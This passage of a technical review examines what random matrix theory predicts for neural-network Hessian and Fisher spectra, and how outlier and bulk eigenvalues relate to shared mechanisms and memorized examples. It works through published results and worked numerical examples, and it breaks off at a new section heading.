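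## What random matrix theory predicts and where real networks differ

Researchers often describe the bulk of a Hessian spectrum as noise and the outliers as signal. To justify this, they need a null model, which is a prediction of the spectrum if the matrix held only noise. Random matrix theory, the study of matrices whose entries are random numbers, provides several such models. In a large matrix the randomness mostly averages out, so the theory can predict the whole distribution of eigenvalues with little uncertainty.

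A network may use a direction even if the corresponding eigenvalue lies within the range that noise would fill. Ruling this out would require the bulk to have the shape of noise and every direction the network uses to be strong enough to leave the bulk, but neither condition holds in general.

The noise arises because a dataset is a finite sample of the inputs a network might receive, and another sample would give somewhat different curvatures. For fixed weights and a fixed dataset, the Hessian is not random, and every eigenvalue, however small, is the actual curvature of the loss on those examples. Calling a direction noise can only mean that its measured curvature would not recur on fresh data. Curvature that comes from one memorized example would not recur either, unless the new sample included that example, so a memorized fact can count as noise by this standard.

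### Spectra of pure noise

The Wigner semicircle law concerns a symmetric N × N matrix whose entries, apart from the symmetry, are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². After division by √N, the density of its eigenvalues approaches

ρ(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²) for λ between −2σ and 2σ,

and zero elsewhere. Half of the eigenvalues are negative, and the density stops abruptly at both ends. Without the division, a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with entries of variance 1 has eigenvalues from about −200 to 200. The entries need not follow a normal distribution.

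The Marchenko-Pastur law concerns averages of outer products. Take n samples, each a list of p independent numbers with mean zero and variance σ², multiply each sample by its own transpose, and average the results. Let γ = p/n. When p and n are both large, the non-zero eigenvalues fill the range from a = σ²(1 − √γ)² to b = σ²(1 + √γ)², with density

ρ(λ) = √((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πγσ²λ).

If there are more variables than samples, the samples cannot span every dimension, and a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

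With 1,000 variables, 4,000 samples and σ² = 1, the ratio γ is 0.25. The true variance is the same in every direction, so with unlimited samples every eigenvalue would equal 1. With 4,000 samples, the eigenvalues spread from 0.25 to 2.25, so sampling noise alone makes the sharpest direction appear nine times as sharp as the flattest.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is also an average of outer products, with weights as the variables and gradients as the samples. Applying the Marchenko-Pastur law to it assumes that the components of a gradient are independent and have equal variance. Gradients that cluster by class violate this assumption, so the law can at best describe what remains after the class structure is removed.

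In 2017, Pennington and Bahri combined the two laws in a model of networks trained on squared error. They gave the Gauss-Newton matrix a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum and the error-weighted term a semicircle, and added them as if their eigenvectors were unrelated. They then derived how the fraction of negative eigenvalues at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, depends on the loss. They concluded that every critical point below a certain loss is a minimum. This makes sense intuitively, because the error-weighted term shrinks with the errors until its negative eigenvalues can no longer outweigh the positive ones of the Gauss-Newton matrix. But the derivation uses the exact shapes of both laws, so Granziol (2020) checked whether real spectra have them in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*.

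### The shape of measured bulks

Granziol computed the Hessian spectra of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, after training on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Both spectra had a tall spike at zero and a lopsided bulk rather than a semicircle, as well as outliers.

The Gauss-Newton matrix of VGG-16 was just as far from the Marchenko-Pastur law. The network has 15.3 million weights and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, or about 300 weights per image. If each image counts as one sample, the law puts more than 99% of the eigenvalues at zero and the rest far from it, with the largest non-zero eigenvalue about 26% above the smallest. If each image counts as 100 samples, one per class, the largest non-zero eigenvalue is still only about 13 times the smallest. Granziol found no gap next to zero. Most of the non-zero eigenvalues were close to zero, and the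 density fell rapidly with distance from it.

The spectrum of the error-weighted term had a sharp peak near zero, where the semicircle is nearly flat. It also had some outliers, which were smaller than those of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Papyan had found no outliers in the error-weighted term.

A few outliers don't change the limiting shape of the rest of the spectrum, so they can't explain why either law fails to fit. The matrix is also large enough for the theory, since the known error bounds shrink roughly as the number of weights to the power −¼, which is about 0.016 for VGG-16.

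Two other families of random matrices had spectra closer to the measured ones. The first consists of products of several independent random matrices, which are a natural candidate because a network applies one weight matrix after another. The eigenvalues of these products cluster near zero. The second consists of sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero. Granziol sampled rows of the VGG-16 Hessian and found that about 84% of the entries were smaller than 0.000001, but sparsity alone did not explain the spectrum.

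Granziol judged these matches largely by eye, but they make the bulk harder to interpret. Products and sparse matrices of random numbers contain nothing learned, so a bulk that doesn't follow the Marchenko-Pastur law could still be another kind of noise. The mismatch removes one argument for calling the bulk noise, but it doesn't show that the bulk contains anything else.

In *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, Liao and Mahoney (2021) derived the shape of the bulk for models that depend on an input x only through a single weighted sum, wᵀx. The Hessian of such a model is the average of ℓ″xxᵀ over examples, where ℓ″ is the second derivative of an example's loss with respect to that sum. If ℓ″ is the same for every example, as with squared error, and the input features are independent with equal variance, the bulk follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.

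Changing the loss function is enough to make the spectrum depart from the Marchenko-Pastur law. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the second derivative ℓ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it never exceeds ¼. In one case it varied little, and the spectrum resembled a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law but did not follow it exactly. With the exponential loss, a few examples can have a very large ℓ″, and the spectrum has a long tail with no upper limit.

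The variances of the input features can also split the bulk. Liao and Mahoney found one bulk when half of the features had variance 1 and half had variance 2, but two bulks when the variances were 1 and 4. Class structure is the usual explanation for Papyan's mini-bulk, and Papyan's subtraction test supports it in VGG11. But a second bulk in another network could reflect the variances of its inputs, so it doesn't prove class structure.

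### Gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues

Random matrix theory also describes how far apart neighbouring eigenvalues lie. If eigenvalues were scattered independently, with an average gap of 1, the gaps s would have density e^(−s), and about 9.5% of them would be smaller than 0.1. In a large symmetric random matrix, the eigenvalues avoid one another. Their gaps closely follow the Wigner surmise,

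ρ(s) = (πs/2) e^(−πs²/4),

under which only about 0.8% are smaller than 0.1.

*Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, 2021) tested whether the gaps between neighbouring Hessian eigenvalues match random matrix theory. It used networks small enough for their eigenvalues to be calculated exactly, because the Lanczos method cannot resolve neighbouring eigenvalues. The networks were handwritten-digit classifiers with between 7,850 and 20,060 weights, a small convolutional network for photographs, and a network trained on bicycle-sharing data. The overall eigenvalue densities were nothing like a semicircle, but the gaps agreed closely with random matrix theory. This agreement required discarding eigenvalues too small to distinguish from zero, which made up between 29% and 40% of the spectrum in one network.

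Eigenvalue spacing that matches the Wigner surmise does not show that the bulk is noise, because the surmise depends on a matrix's symmetry and hardly at all on where its entries come from. Physicists find the same spacing in the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which physical laws determine. Baskerville and colleagues also saw no discernible difference in spacing between trained and untrained networks, so this statistic cannot show which directions a network has learned to use.

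### Signals too weak to leave the bulk

Even if the bulk had exactly the predicted shape, real signals could be hidden in it. In the example with 1,000 variables and 4,000 samples, a signal would be a direction along which the true variance is ℓ instead of 1. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved for complex-valued Gaussian data that the largest measured eigenvalue separates from the rest if and only if some true variance exceeds a critical value. This critical value is the detection threshold, and the abrupt change that occurs there is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition.

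They conjectured that real-valued data have the same threshold. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, set out the proofs for real data, which need not be Gaussian. For large matrices with noise of variance 1, the results are:

- The signal produces an outlier only if ℓ > 1 + √γ.
- The outlier appears at ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1), which is always above the true value.
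- The squared overlap between the measured eigenvector and the true direction is [1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)] above the threshold and zero below it.

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 1 means they coincide. With γ = 0.25, the noise eigenvalues end at 2.25 and the threshold is 1.5.

| True variance along the signal | Largest measured eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
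|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.25 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10.28 | 0.97 |

A signal of 3 produces an eigenvalue well above the noise, and its eigenvector points mostly in the true direction. A signal of 1.4 produces no outlier, even though the data vary 40% more in that direction than in any other. The top eigenvector doesn't help find this signal either, because in a finite sample some direction always reaches 2.25 by chance. With more than 6,250 samples, γ would fall below 0.16 and the same signal would produce an outlier. Whether a direction is in the bulk therefore depends on how much data went into the matrix.

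The formulas apply directly to at least one Hessian. Liao and Mahoney considered logistic regression with all weights at zero, where every prediction has probability ½ and the second derivative of the loss, ℓ″, is therefore ¼ for every example. If the inputs have mean μ and variance 1 in every direction, the Hessian's eigenvalues are those of the example above divided by four, with ℓ = 1 + ‖μ‖². When ‖μ‖² = 2, the outlier is at 3.375/4 ≈ 0.84. In their simulations with 512 variables and 2,048 examples, again a ratio of 0.25, the positions and overlaps closely matched the predictions.

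The threshold is higher for patterns that occur in fewer examples. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, analysed a classifier with k equally common classes. The examples of each class form a Gaussian cloud with variance 1/λ in every direction, and the class means have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. With the weights at zero, the part of the Hessian belonging to one class's weights has outliers only if

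λ > k/√φ,

where φ is the number of examples per input dimension. At φ = 4, three classes need λ above 1.5, and 100 classes need λ above 50. Each class supplies only 1/k of the data, so it adds a variance of only 1/k along its own mean.

Suppose there are 100 classes and λ = 40. A classifier that knew the class means would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the Hessian at zero weights has no outliers, and all 100 class-mean directions are hidden in the bulk, so the formula doesn't support the idea that the bulk contains nothing useful. It gives some support to the idea that outliers favour widely shared patterns, because a rarer pattern has to be stronger to produce an outlier.

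These results concern a few signals against uniform noise. *Mesoscopic Perturbations of Large Random Matrices* (Huang, 2014) extended the theory to a number of signals that grows with the matrix, provided they remain a vanishing share of its dimensions. The 8,192 large eigenvalues in the language model of Meterez and colleagues are about 0.005% of the spectrum, so their number alone does not necessarily prevent the theory from applying. The power-law tail below them is harder to handle because it provides no uniform background from which to calculate a threshold.

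### A test with different batch sizes

Because the theory says how sampling noise shifts an outlier, researchers can test it by changing the amount of data. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, wrote the Hessian on a batch of b examples as

H = s(b)X + A.

Here A is the true Hessian, averaged over every possible input, X is a noise matrix, and s(b) is a factor that shrinks as the batch grows. The noise can have almost any spectrum. The main assumptions are that A has a few outliers and is otherwise close to low rank, and that the eigenvectors of X have no preferred directions.

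In the simplest version, the noise has a semicircular spectrum with radius σ for a batch of one, and s(b) = 1/√b. A true outlier θ then appears at about θ + σ²/(4bθ), so small batches exaggerate outliers, especially weak ones. If σ = 20, an outlier of 10 appears at 11 in batches of ten and at 10.1 in batches of 100, while an outlier of 5 appears at 7 and 5.2 respectively.

The researchers fitted a more flexible version to the five largest eigenvalues of three networks, using ten batches of each size. Before training, the fit was excellent for all three. For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it soon worsened but became good again towards the end. For VGG16, it failed almost completely by the last epoch, and for a small network trained on handwritten digits, it was already poor after one epoch. The best-fitting exponent in s(b) was also generally not ½.

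A bad fit means that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the theory works best on networks with smoother loss surfaces. For two of the three networks, the theory described the outliers well only before the network had learned anything. This is a serious weakness in a null model meant to isolate what training adds.

### Outliers that emerge during training

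A direction can cross the detection threshold during training. In the model with k classes, Ben Arous and colleagues tracked the spectrum during stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, starting from zero weights. When λ is above the threshold, the part of the Hessian for a given class's weights starts with k equal outliers. One soon grows, and its eigenvector turns towards that class's mean, while the other k − 1 shrink. To a first approximation, the bulk doesn't change.

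If λ is slightly below the threshold, there are no outliers at the start of training. After a short period of training, an outlier can emerge whose eigenvector is correlated with the class mean. The class mean was a real feature of the data from the start, but a researcher who inspected only the first checkpoint would have dismissed it as noise.

In *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) proved that the learned weights lie along outlier directions when the data form well-separated clusters. In a one-layer classifier with k classes, each class's weight vector soon lies almost entirely within the span of the top k eigenvectors of that class's part of the Hessian. The high-curvature directions in this model therefore contain nearly everything the network has learned.

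The data in their second task form four clusters but have only two labels. The clusters centred on μ and −μ have label 1, and those centred on ν and −ν have label 0. No straight boundary separates the labels, so the network needs a hidden layer. During training, four outlier eigenvalues emerged in the second layer's part of the Hessian, as many as there are clusters. Each cluster produces its own pattern of hidden activations, and the outlier eigenvectors lie approximately in the span of those four patterns.

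Training sometimes ended in a poor solution that recognized only some of the clusters, and the number of emerging outliers then matched the number of clusters the network could distinguish. This is better evidence that outliers can reflect what a network has learned internally than a match with the number of labels would be. Each outlier here is also clearly connected to sharing, because a quarter of all inputs produce the same pattern of hidden activations.

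The theorems do not establish how narrower behaviours would compare, because they require strong signals and a fixed, small number of clusters. They also assume that training uses each example only once, which gives the network little opportunity to memorize individual examples.

### Outliers without a learned behaviour

A classifier with all weights at zero has learned nothing and gives every class the same probability on every input. Ben Arous and colleagues show that its Hessian still has outliers along the class means whenever λ is above the threshold. These outliers reflect what the data would allow the classifier to learn.

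The number of outliers also depends on the choice of matrix. With three classes, φ = 4 and λ = 2, each class's part of the Hessian has three outliers when the network's weights are zero. For the same network and data, the corresponding part of the empirical Fisher has one, because it gives more weight to examples of that class and less to the others.

Random initialization can add outlier eigenvalues unrelated to the classes. Their eigenvectors are correlated with the initial random weights and orthogonal to every class mean. Ben Arous and colleagues call these outliers "spurious".

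An activation function can also produce an outlier. In the four-cluster task, the second layer's part of the Hessian already had one outlier before training, which Ben Arous and colleagues attribute to ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a hidden layer has 20 units whose inputs are independent standard normal numbers. After ReLU, each unit has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. In the average outer product of the activations, the direction that raises all 20 units together has eigenvalue 0.34 + 20 × 0.40² ≈ 3.5, and the other eigenvalues are all 0.34. Every input shares this direction, as with the output biases discussed earlier, but it stands out only because the activations cannot be negative.

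Some outliers disappear as the matrix grows. Liao and Mahoney saw an isolated eigenvalue in a model for recovering hidden parameters from squared measurements. Their theory predicts that the bulk will absorb this eigenvalue as the numbers of variables and examples grow, because the bulk in that model has no upper limit.

They also found an outlier on the flat side of the bulk. They used logistic regression with mean-zero inputs and coin-flip labels, so there was nothing to learn, and chose the weight vector w independently of the data. At a moderate length of w, one eigenvalue separated below all the others, with an eigenvector pointing roughly along w. Inputs that extend far along w receive confident predictions, which make the factor p(1 − p) small, so the average curvature in that direction is low.

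As Liao and Mahoney increased the norm of w further, the isolated eigenvalue moved back towards the bulk, but its eigenvector became steadily better aligned with w. In simulations where the norm was very large, the eigenvector aligned almost perfectly with w even though the eigenvalue was barely separate from the bulk. The eigenvalue's distance from the bulk was therefore a poor guide to how much its eigenvector revealed about the model.

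## What it means for a learned behaviour to be shared, and why averaging might reveal it

An eigenvalue's position depends on more than what the network has learned, but it might still help show whether a learned behaviour is shared. This is because population curvature is an average over examples, and averaging emphasises what the examples have in common. How much the position reveals depends on what "shared" means, and the word has at least three senses in this literature.

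### Sharing across inputs, tasks and models

A weight direction is shared across inputs if the network's outputs are sensitive to changes along it for many inputs, and idiosyncratic if they are sensitive for only one or a few.

A direction is shared across tasks if it matters for different kinds of problem, such as addition and translation. A direction that serves only one task can still matter for many inputs. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) study small transformers where this can happen. Each input is a list of (x, y) pairs that follow a hidden rule, y = wᵀx, and the network has to predict the last y. The weight vector w comes from a fixed set, so a network can either learn to infer any w from the pairs or memorize the vectors in the set. If the set had 20 vectors, machinery tied to one of them would serve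 5% of inputs, which could be any number of different lists, but it would be useless for a new w.

Finally, networks that start from different random weights may all learn the same direction or mechanism. This is evidence that the data and the architecture favour it, but it doesn't show that many inputs rely on it. If a software licence appears thousands of times in the training text, every network might memorize it. Conversely, two networks might each use a single mechanism for all their inputs, but the mechanism might differ between them.

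### Why independently trained networks have similar top eigenvectors

*Dissecting Hessian* (Wu et al., 2020) compared the sharpest directions of independently trained image classifiers. For each layer, the study took the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of that layer's block of the Hessian. It measured the overlap between two such spaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. Two random k-dimensional spaces in d dimensions have an average overlap of k/d.

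Copies of a network trained from different random starts usually have almost orthogonal weights. Yet among five such copies of each of several variants of LeNet5, VGG11 and ResNet18, the top Hessian eigenspaces overlapped far more than expected by chance in most layers. The overlap peaked when k, the dimension of the eigenspace, was close to m, the number of outputs of the layer. The same pattern appeared across 16 LeNet5 networks trained with different learning rates, momentum and weight decay.

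The explanation uses K-FAC's factorization of a layer's curvature into an activation part and a gradient part. Most layers receive activations that have passed through ReLU, so the mean activation dominates the variation around it, as in the earlier example with 20 units. Wu and colleagues found that the top eigenvector of the activation part almost coincided with the mean activation, with an average squared cosine of 0.997. Each of the layer's top m eigenvectors then combines this input direction with a different output direction. Since the layer has m outputs, those m directions span the output space whatever they are individually. At k = m, the overlap between two networks therefore reduces to the squared cosine between their mean activations.

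That cosine tends to be large for any two lists of non-negative numbers, even if they are unrelated. For example, two lists of 400 independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an average squared cosine of 0.0025, but dropping the minus signs raises that average to about 0.41.

Below k = m, the overlap shrinks roughly in proportion to k/m. Reordering a layer's hidden neurons, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is no reason for the individual output directions of two networks to match. In one layer of a digit classifier with 200 neurons per hidden layer, the overlap was only about 0.012 at k = 9. This is about 50 times the chance level of 9/40,000, but the two sets of leading directions are still almost at right angles. In the output layer, the overlap was high from the first eigenvector onwards, because each output belongs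 to a fixed class and cannot be swapped with another.

Batch normalization tests this account because it recentres activations around zero. In a LeNet5 with batch normalization, the peak disappeared from every layer except the first, whose input is the image.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks have learned the same mechanism. Much of the high overlap comes from activations that cannot be negative. Low overlap can come from the order of the neurons alone, since shuffling a network's hidden neurons changes the eigenvectors without changing the function the network computes. A fair comparison of hidden layers would have to match up the neurons first.

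### The averaging argument

The case for reading sharing off the spectrum concerns sharing across inputs. Merullo and colleagues and Bernstein and colleagues both make it, and it comes down to four premises:

1. The population Fisher matrix is the mean of the per-example matrices, F = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ, so its curvature along a direction v is the mean of the examples' own curvatures, vᵀFᵢv.
2. When many inputs rely on the same mechanism, their matrices have curvature along the same directions, and these contributions add up.
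3. When the network memorizes an example, its output on that example depends on directions that hardly affect any other. Only one of the n terms is then large, and the mean is 1/n of it.
4. No private direction is so sharp that it stays ahead of the shared ones after division by n.

If all four premises hold, the top of the spectrum contains shared directions and the private ones lie further down. Premise 1 is exact, as it is for the Hessian. The others are claims about trained networks. Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it concerns how strong the private directions are rather than how they are arranged.

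Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Each has curvature 1 along a direction s that they all share, and curvature 50 along a private direction pᵢ of its own, with all 1,001 directions at right angles. Then

Fᵢ = ssᵀ + 50pᵢpᵢᵀ, and F = ssᵀ + 0.05 Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ.

A private direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one when measured on its own example. In the population matrix, the private direction has curvature 50/1,000 = 0.05 and the shared direction has curvature 1, so the shared direction is 20 times as sharp. A memorized example can therefore be sharp when measured alone even though the direction it depends on is flat on average.

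The shared direction has the largest eigenvalue in this spectrum but accounts for little of the total curvature. The 1,000 private directions contribute 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 of the total of 51, or 98%. Most of a network's sensitivity can therefore lie in the bulk, spread over many nearly flat directions.

The result also depends on how many examples go into the matrix. With 10 examples instead of 1,000, each private direction would have curvature 5 and would rank above the shared one. With 10,000, its curvature would be 0.005, a tenth of its value with 1,000. If the sample leaves out a memorized example, that example's private direction has no curvature and can't be distinguished in the matrix from a direction the network never uses.

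Averaging the Fisher matrix over examples dilutes idiosyncratic sharp directions, although Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel in the average". Each vᵀFᵢv is zero or positive, so the terms cannot cancel, and dividing their sum by n only dilutes each example's contribution. Gradients can cancel because two examples may pull a weight in opposite directions. Hessians can too, because their error-weighted term may be negative, so curvatures of 50 and −50 on two examples average to zero. The difference matters in practice because computing the Fisher matrix on the memorized example alone reverses the dilution and restores the private direction's full curvature of 50.

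### The evidence that memorized examples are sharp

The claim that memorized examples are individually sharp rests largely on experiments with image classifiers. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss on a single training image curves as its pixels change. They estimated the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels) by nudging the image in ten random directions and recording how the gradient changed. They averaged the result over all epochs (passes through the training data).

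They compared these values with published memorization scores. An example's score is the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. If the network labels an image correctly 95% of the time with it in the training set and 10% without it, the image's score is 0.85. Computing these scores for a whole dataset took thousands of trained networks, whereas the curvature measure needs one. The cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These figures overstate the match somewhat because both lists consist mainly of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of absolute values drawn from a normal distribution would have a cosine similarity of about 0.64.

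A test with deliberately wrong labels is more convincing because it has a known answer. Garg and colleagues mislabelled 1% of the training images and trained networks on the result. A random mislabelled image had higher curvature than a random untouched one essentially 100% of the time for handwritten digits, 97.4% for CIFAR-10 and 90.9% for CIFAR-100. Guessing would give 50%. With 10% mislabelled, the figures fell to 99.9%, 92.9% and 84.3%. The method also found errors already in the datasets. When the team trained without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels.

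All these measurements are of curvature with respect to the input, but the averaging argument needs curvature with respect to the weights. Merullo and colleagues note the difference and say it is unimportant here, which a short calculation partly supports. If the first layer computes Wx, moving the input by a small step δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights changes the output by the same amount, so it has the same effect on the loss. An example that is sharp along δ is therefore also sharp along this weight direction. For steps of unit length, the weight curvature is ‖x‖²/‖Wδ‖² times the input curvature. With ‖x‖ = 10, ‖Wδ‖ = 2 and an input curvature of 8, the weight curvature is 200.

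But the same weight change also affects other images. For an image x′, it moves the layer's output by Wδ times xᵀx′/‖x‖², a factor well above zero if the two images have similar pixels. Input sharpness therefore implies that some weight direction is sharp for the example, but it doesn't establish premise 3's requirement that the direction be private to that example.

Curvature also depends on when in training it is measured. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then fell. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to the softmax function. Once every image is classified correctly, training keeps pushing the scores apart, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and small changes no longer affect them much. This is why they average curvature over epochs. The 5,000 most memorized images had higher curvature than the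 average training image in every epoch. Still, a fully trained network may have much less curvature on its memorized examples than it had while learning them, and most of the spectra discussed here come from a single checkpoint late in training.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, give a theoretical reason for the pattern. They prove that, with high probability and under assumptions about the training method and the data,

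memorization score ≤ (average input curvature)/L + c,

where L is the largest possible loss and c does not depend on the example. On this bound, a strongly memorized example must have high input curvature unless c is large. The converse doesn't follow, so a sharp example need not be memorized.

Two details weaken the theorem's support for the averaging argument. The bound uses the curvature of a network trained without the example, which describes how unusual the example is relative to what the network learned, not how memorizing it changes the loss. The constant c also contains several error terms multiplied by roughly the number of training examples. One of them measures how much the average loss changes when a single example is removed. With 50,000 examples and L = 1, this change must be below 1/50,000 to keep the term below 1, the maximum memorization score. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore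 rely on experiments to show that the relationship between curvature and memorization is useful, and they found it to be roughly linear on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The link between sharpness and memorization may not hold for every kind of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines image generators, which can memorize and reproduce training images. Average input curvature was a good indicator of whether a model had memorized its data. On a dataset of faces, the curvature of held-out images began to diverge from that of training images when copying accelerated. But the curvature of an individual image did not predict well how often the model copied it.

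### Whether memorized examples have directions of their own

Premise 3 needs evidence about the direction of the sensitivity as well as its size. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, collected the last-layer gradient of every training example in several image classifiers. They subtracted the mean gradient and measured how many directions the resulting gradients occupied. They used the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after rescaling them to add up to 1. Ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant one gives a value close to 1.

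The effective rank peaked at about 29 with clean labels and at about 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted. When examples were removed one at a time at the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 whose removal lowered the effective rank most had corrupted labels, depending on the dataset and the network. When the wrong labels were natural human errors instead of random ones, the share was 94%.

A wrong label can produce a last-layer gradient in a new direction. This gradient is the outer product of the error on each class and the activations that enter the layer. A picture of a cat with the label "truck" has the activations of a cat but an error that pushes the truck score up, a combination that correctly labelled pictures rarely produce. The direction need not be unique to one picture, because any other cat with the label "truck" produces a similar gradient.

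The effect lasted only until the networks had fitted the corrupted labels. The effective rank then collapsed, and individual examples no longer stood out. The gradients in this experiment use the dataset's labels, as the empirical Fisher does, so they shrink when the network fits an example. The results support premise 3 for examples that a network is still memorizing, but they are much weaker evidence about where a trained network stores what it has memorized.

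Wu and colleagues trained some of their classifiers on random labels, which a network can only memorize because no general rule predicts them. In the spectra they show, a gap separates the largest eigenvalues, roughly one per class, from the rest, both before training and after training on true labels. The gap disappears after training on random labels. The number of classes is the same in both cases, so it does not guarantee outliers by itself. Following the averaging argument, the reason may be that images with the same random label have nothing in common, so their gradients do not reinforce each other.

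### High curvature without wide use

A direction can have high curvature without being shared, even if sharing tends to produce high curvature. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 examples in the dataset are sensitive to a direction, each with curvature 200. Its population curvature is 10 × 200/1,000 = 2, twice that of the direction that every example shares. Premise 4 fails here, since the direction with the largest eigenvalue matters for only 1% of the data. Another direction, with curvature 1 on each of 200 examples, has a population curvature of only 0.2.

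An eigenvalue is therefore the fraction of examples that are sensitive to its direction (the prevalence) multiplied by the average sensitivity of those examples.

Small groups of examples can have strong effects in real training. Rosenfeld (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, describes paired groups of unusual training examples with large, consistent features that dominate a network's output. The two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, so early training enters a narrow valley in which they balance. As the valley sharpens, the loss alternates between being high on one group and high on the other. The gradients can cancel at the bottom of the valley, but the curvatures add up because a step in either direction raises the loss on one of the groups. Some of a network's sharpest directions may therefore come from a small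 set of atypical examples.

Flat directions are just as ambiguous. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did their work, argues that moving along a flat direction changes the loss for very few examples. But a population curvature of 0.05 can also come from all 1,000 examples having curvature 0.05 each, in which case the whole dataset shares the direction and its effect is weak.

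### The participation ratio

Separating prevalence from sensitivity requires the individual contributions that the average conceals. Bernstein and colleagues, who went on to measure them in image classifiers, define the contribution of example i to an eigenvector u as cᵢ = uᵀFᵢu. The participation ratio of the eigenvector is

Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²).

If m of the n examples each contribute with strength c and the rest contribute nothing, the numerator is m²c² and the denominator is nmc². The strength cancels, leaving Ψ = m/n, the fraction of examples that contribute. The ratio ranges from 1/n, when a single example supplies all the curvature, to 1, when all examples supply the same amount.

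| Direction | Examples affected | Curvature on each | Population curvature | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private | 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Narrow but strong | 10 | 200 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Broad but weak | 200 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The narrow but strong direction ranks first by population curvature but third by participation ratio, behind the broad but weak one. The two measures are equal in two rows only because the curvature on each affected example there is 1. Making a direction ten times as sharp for every example multiplies its eigenvalue by ten but leaves its participation ratio unchanged.

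The contributions are easy to compute for a given direction u. Since Fᵢ = JᵀSJ for one example, we only need to find Ju, the rate at which each of the network's scores changes along u. With softmax, cᵢ is the variance of these rates under the model's own probabilities.

Bernstein and colleagues also use a restricted ratio, whose numerator includes only one group of examples, such as memorized examples. The restricted ratios of two groups do not generally add up to the full ratio. If 5 of the 10 examples in the narrow but strong direction are memorized and the other 5 are ordinary, each group has a restricted ratio of 0.0025, while the full ratio is 0.01.

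When contributions are unequal, the participation ratio measures how evenly the curvature is spread across examples, not how many examples contribute. If 999 examples contribute 1 each and one contributes 1,000, every example is sensitive to the direction, but the ratio is only about 0.004. Differences in the model's confidence can make contributions unequal, because the factor S in Fᵢ shrinks as predictions become more certain. A mechanism that works on every input could therefore have a low ratio because the model is confident on most of them.

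A high ratio doesn't imply computation on the input, since the output biases discussed earlier do none and have a ratio of 1. The ratio also doesn't measure how many tasks a direction affects. Suppose the 1,000 examples come from five tasks, with 200 examples each. The broad but weak direction has a participation ratio of 0.2 whether it affects every example of one task or 40 examples of each. We can distinguish these cases by adding up the contributions within each task and applying the formula to the five totals, which gives 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

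A more serious difficulty is that a high participation ratio in the bulk, where many eigenvalues are nearly equal, can be an artefact of how the eigenvectors mix private directions. The 1,000 private directions in the worked example all have population curvature 0.05, so any combination of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue, and a computer may return any of these. Every example contributes 0.05 to the curvature along the equal blend of all 1,000, which gives the blend a ratio of 1, although no two examples depend on the same private direction. A random blend has a ratio of about one third. Real eigenvalues are seldom exactly equal, but when they are close, even slight overlaps between private directions can mix their eigenvectors. In the example, rotating the eigenvectors within the space they span until their ratios are as low as possible recovers the private directions.

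## What the bulk contains

The averaging argument explains why private directions should lie low in the spectrum, but other directions can lie there too. A direction may be flat because the outputs do not depend on it, because its effect appears only in higher derivatives of the loss, or because it belongs to a useful mechanism that is weak or rarely needed. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by taking larger steps along the direction or by measuring its curvature on other data.

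### Weights that can change without changing any output

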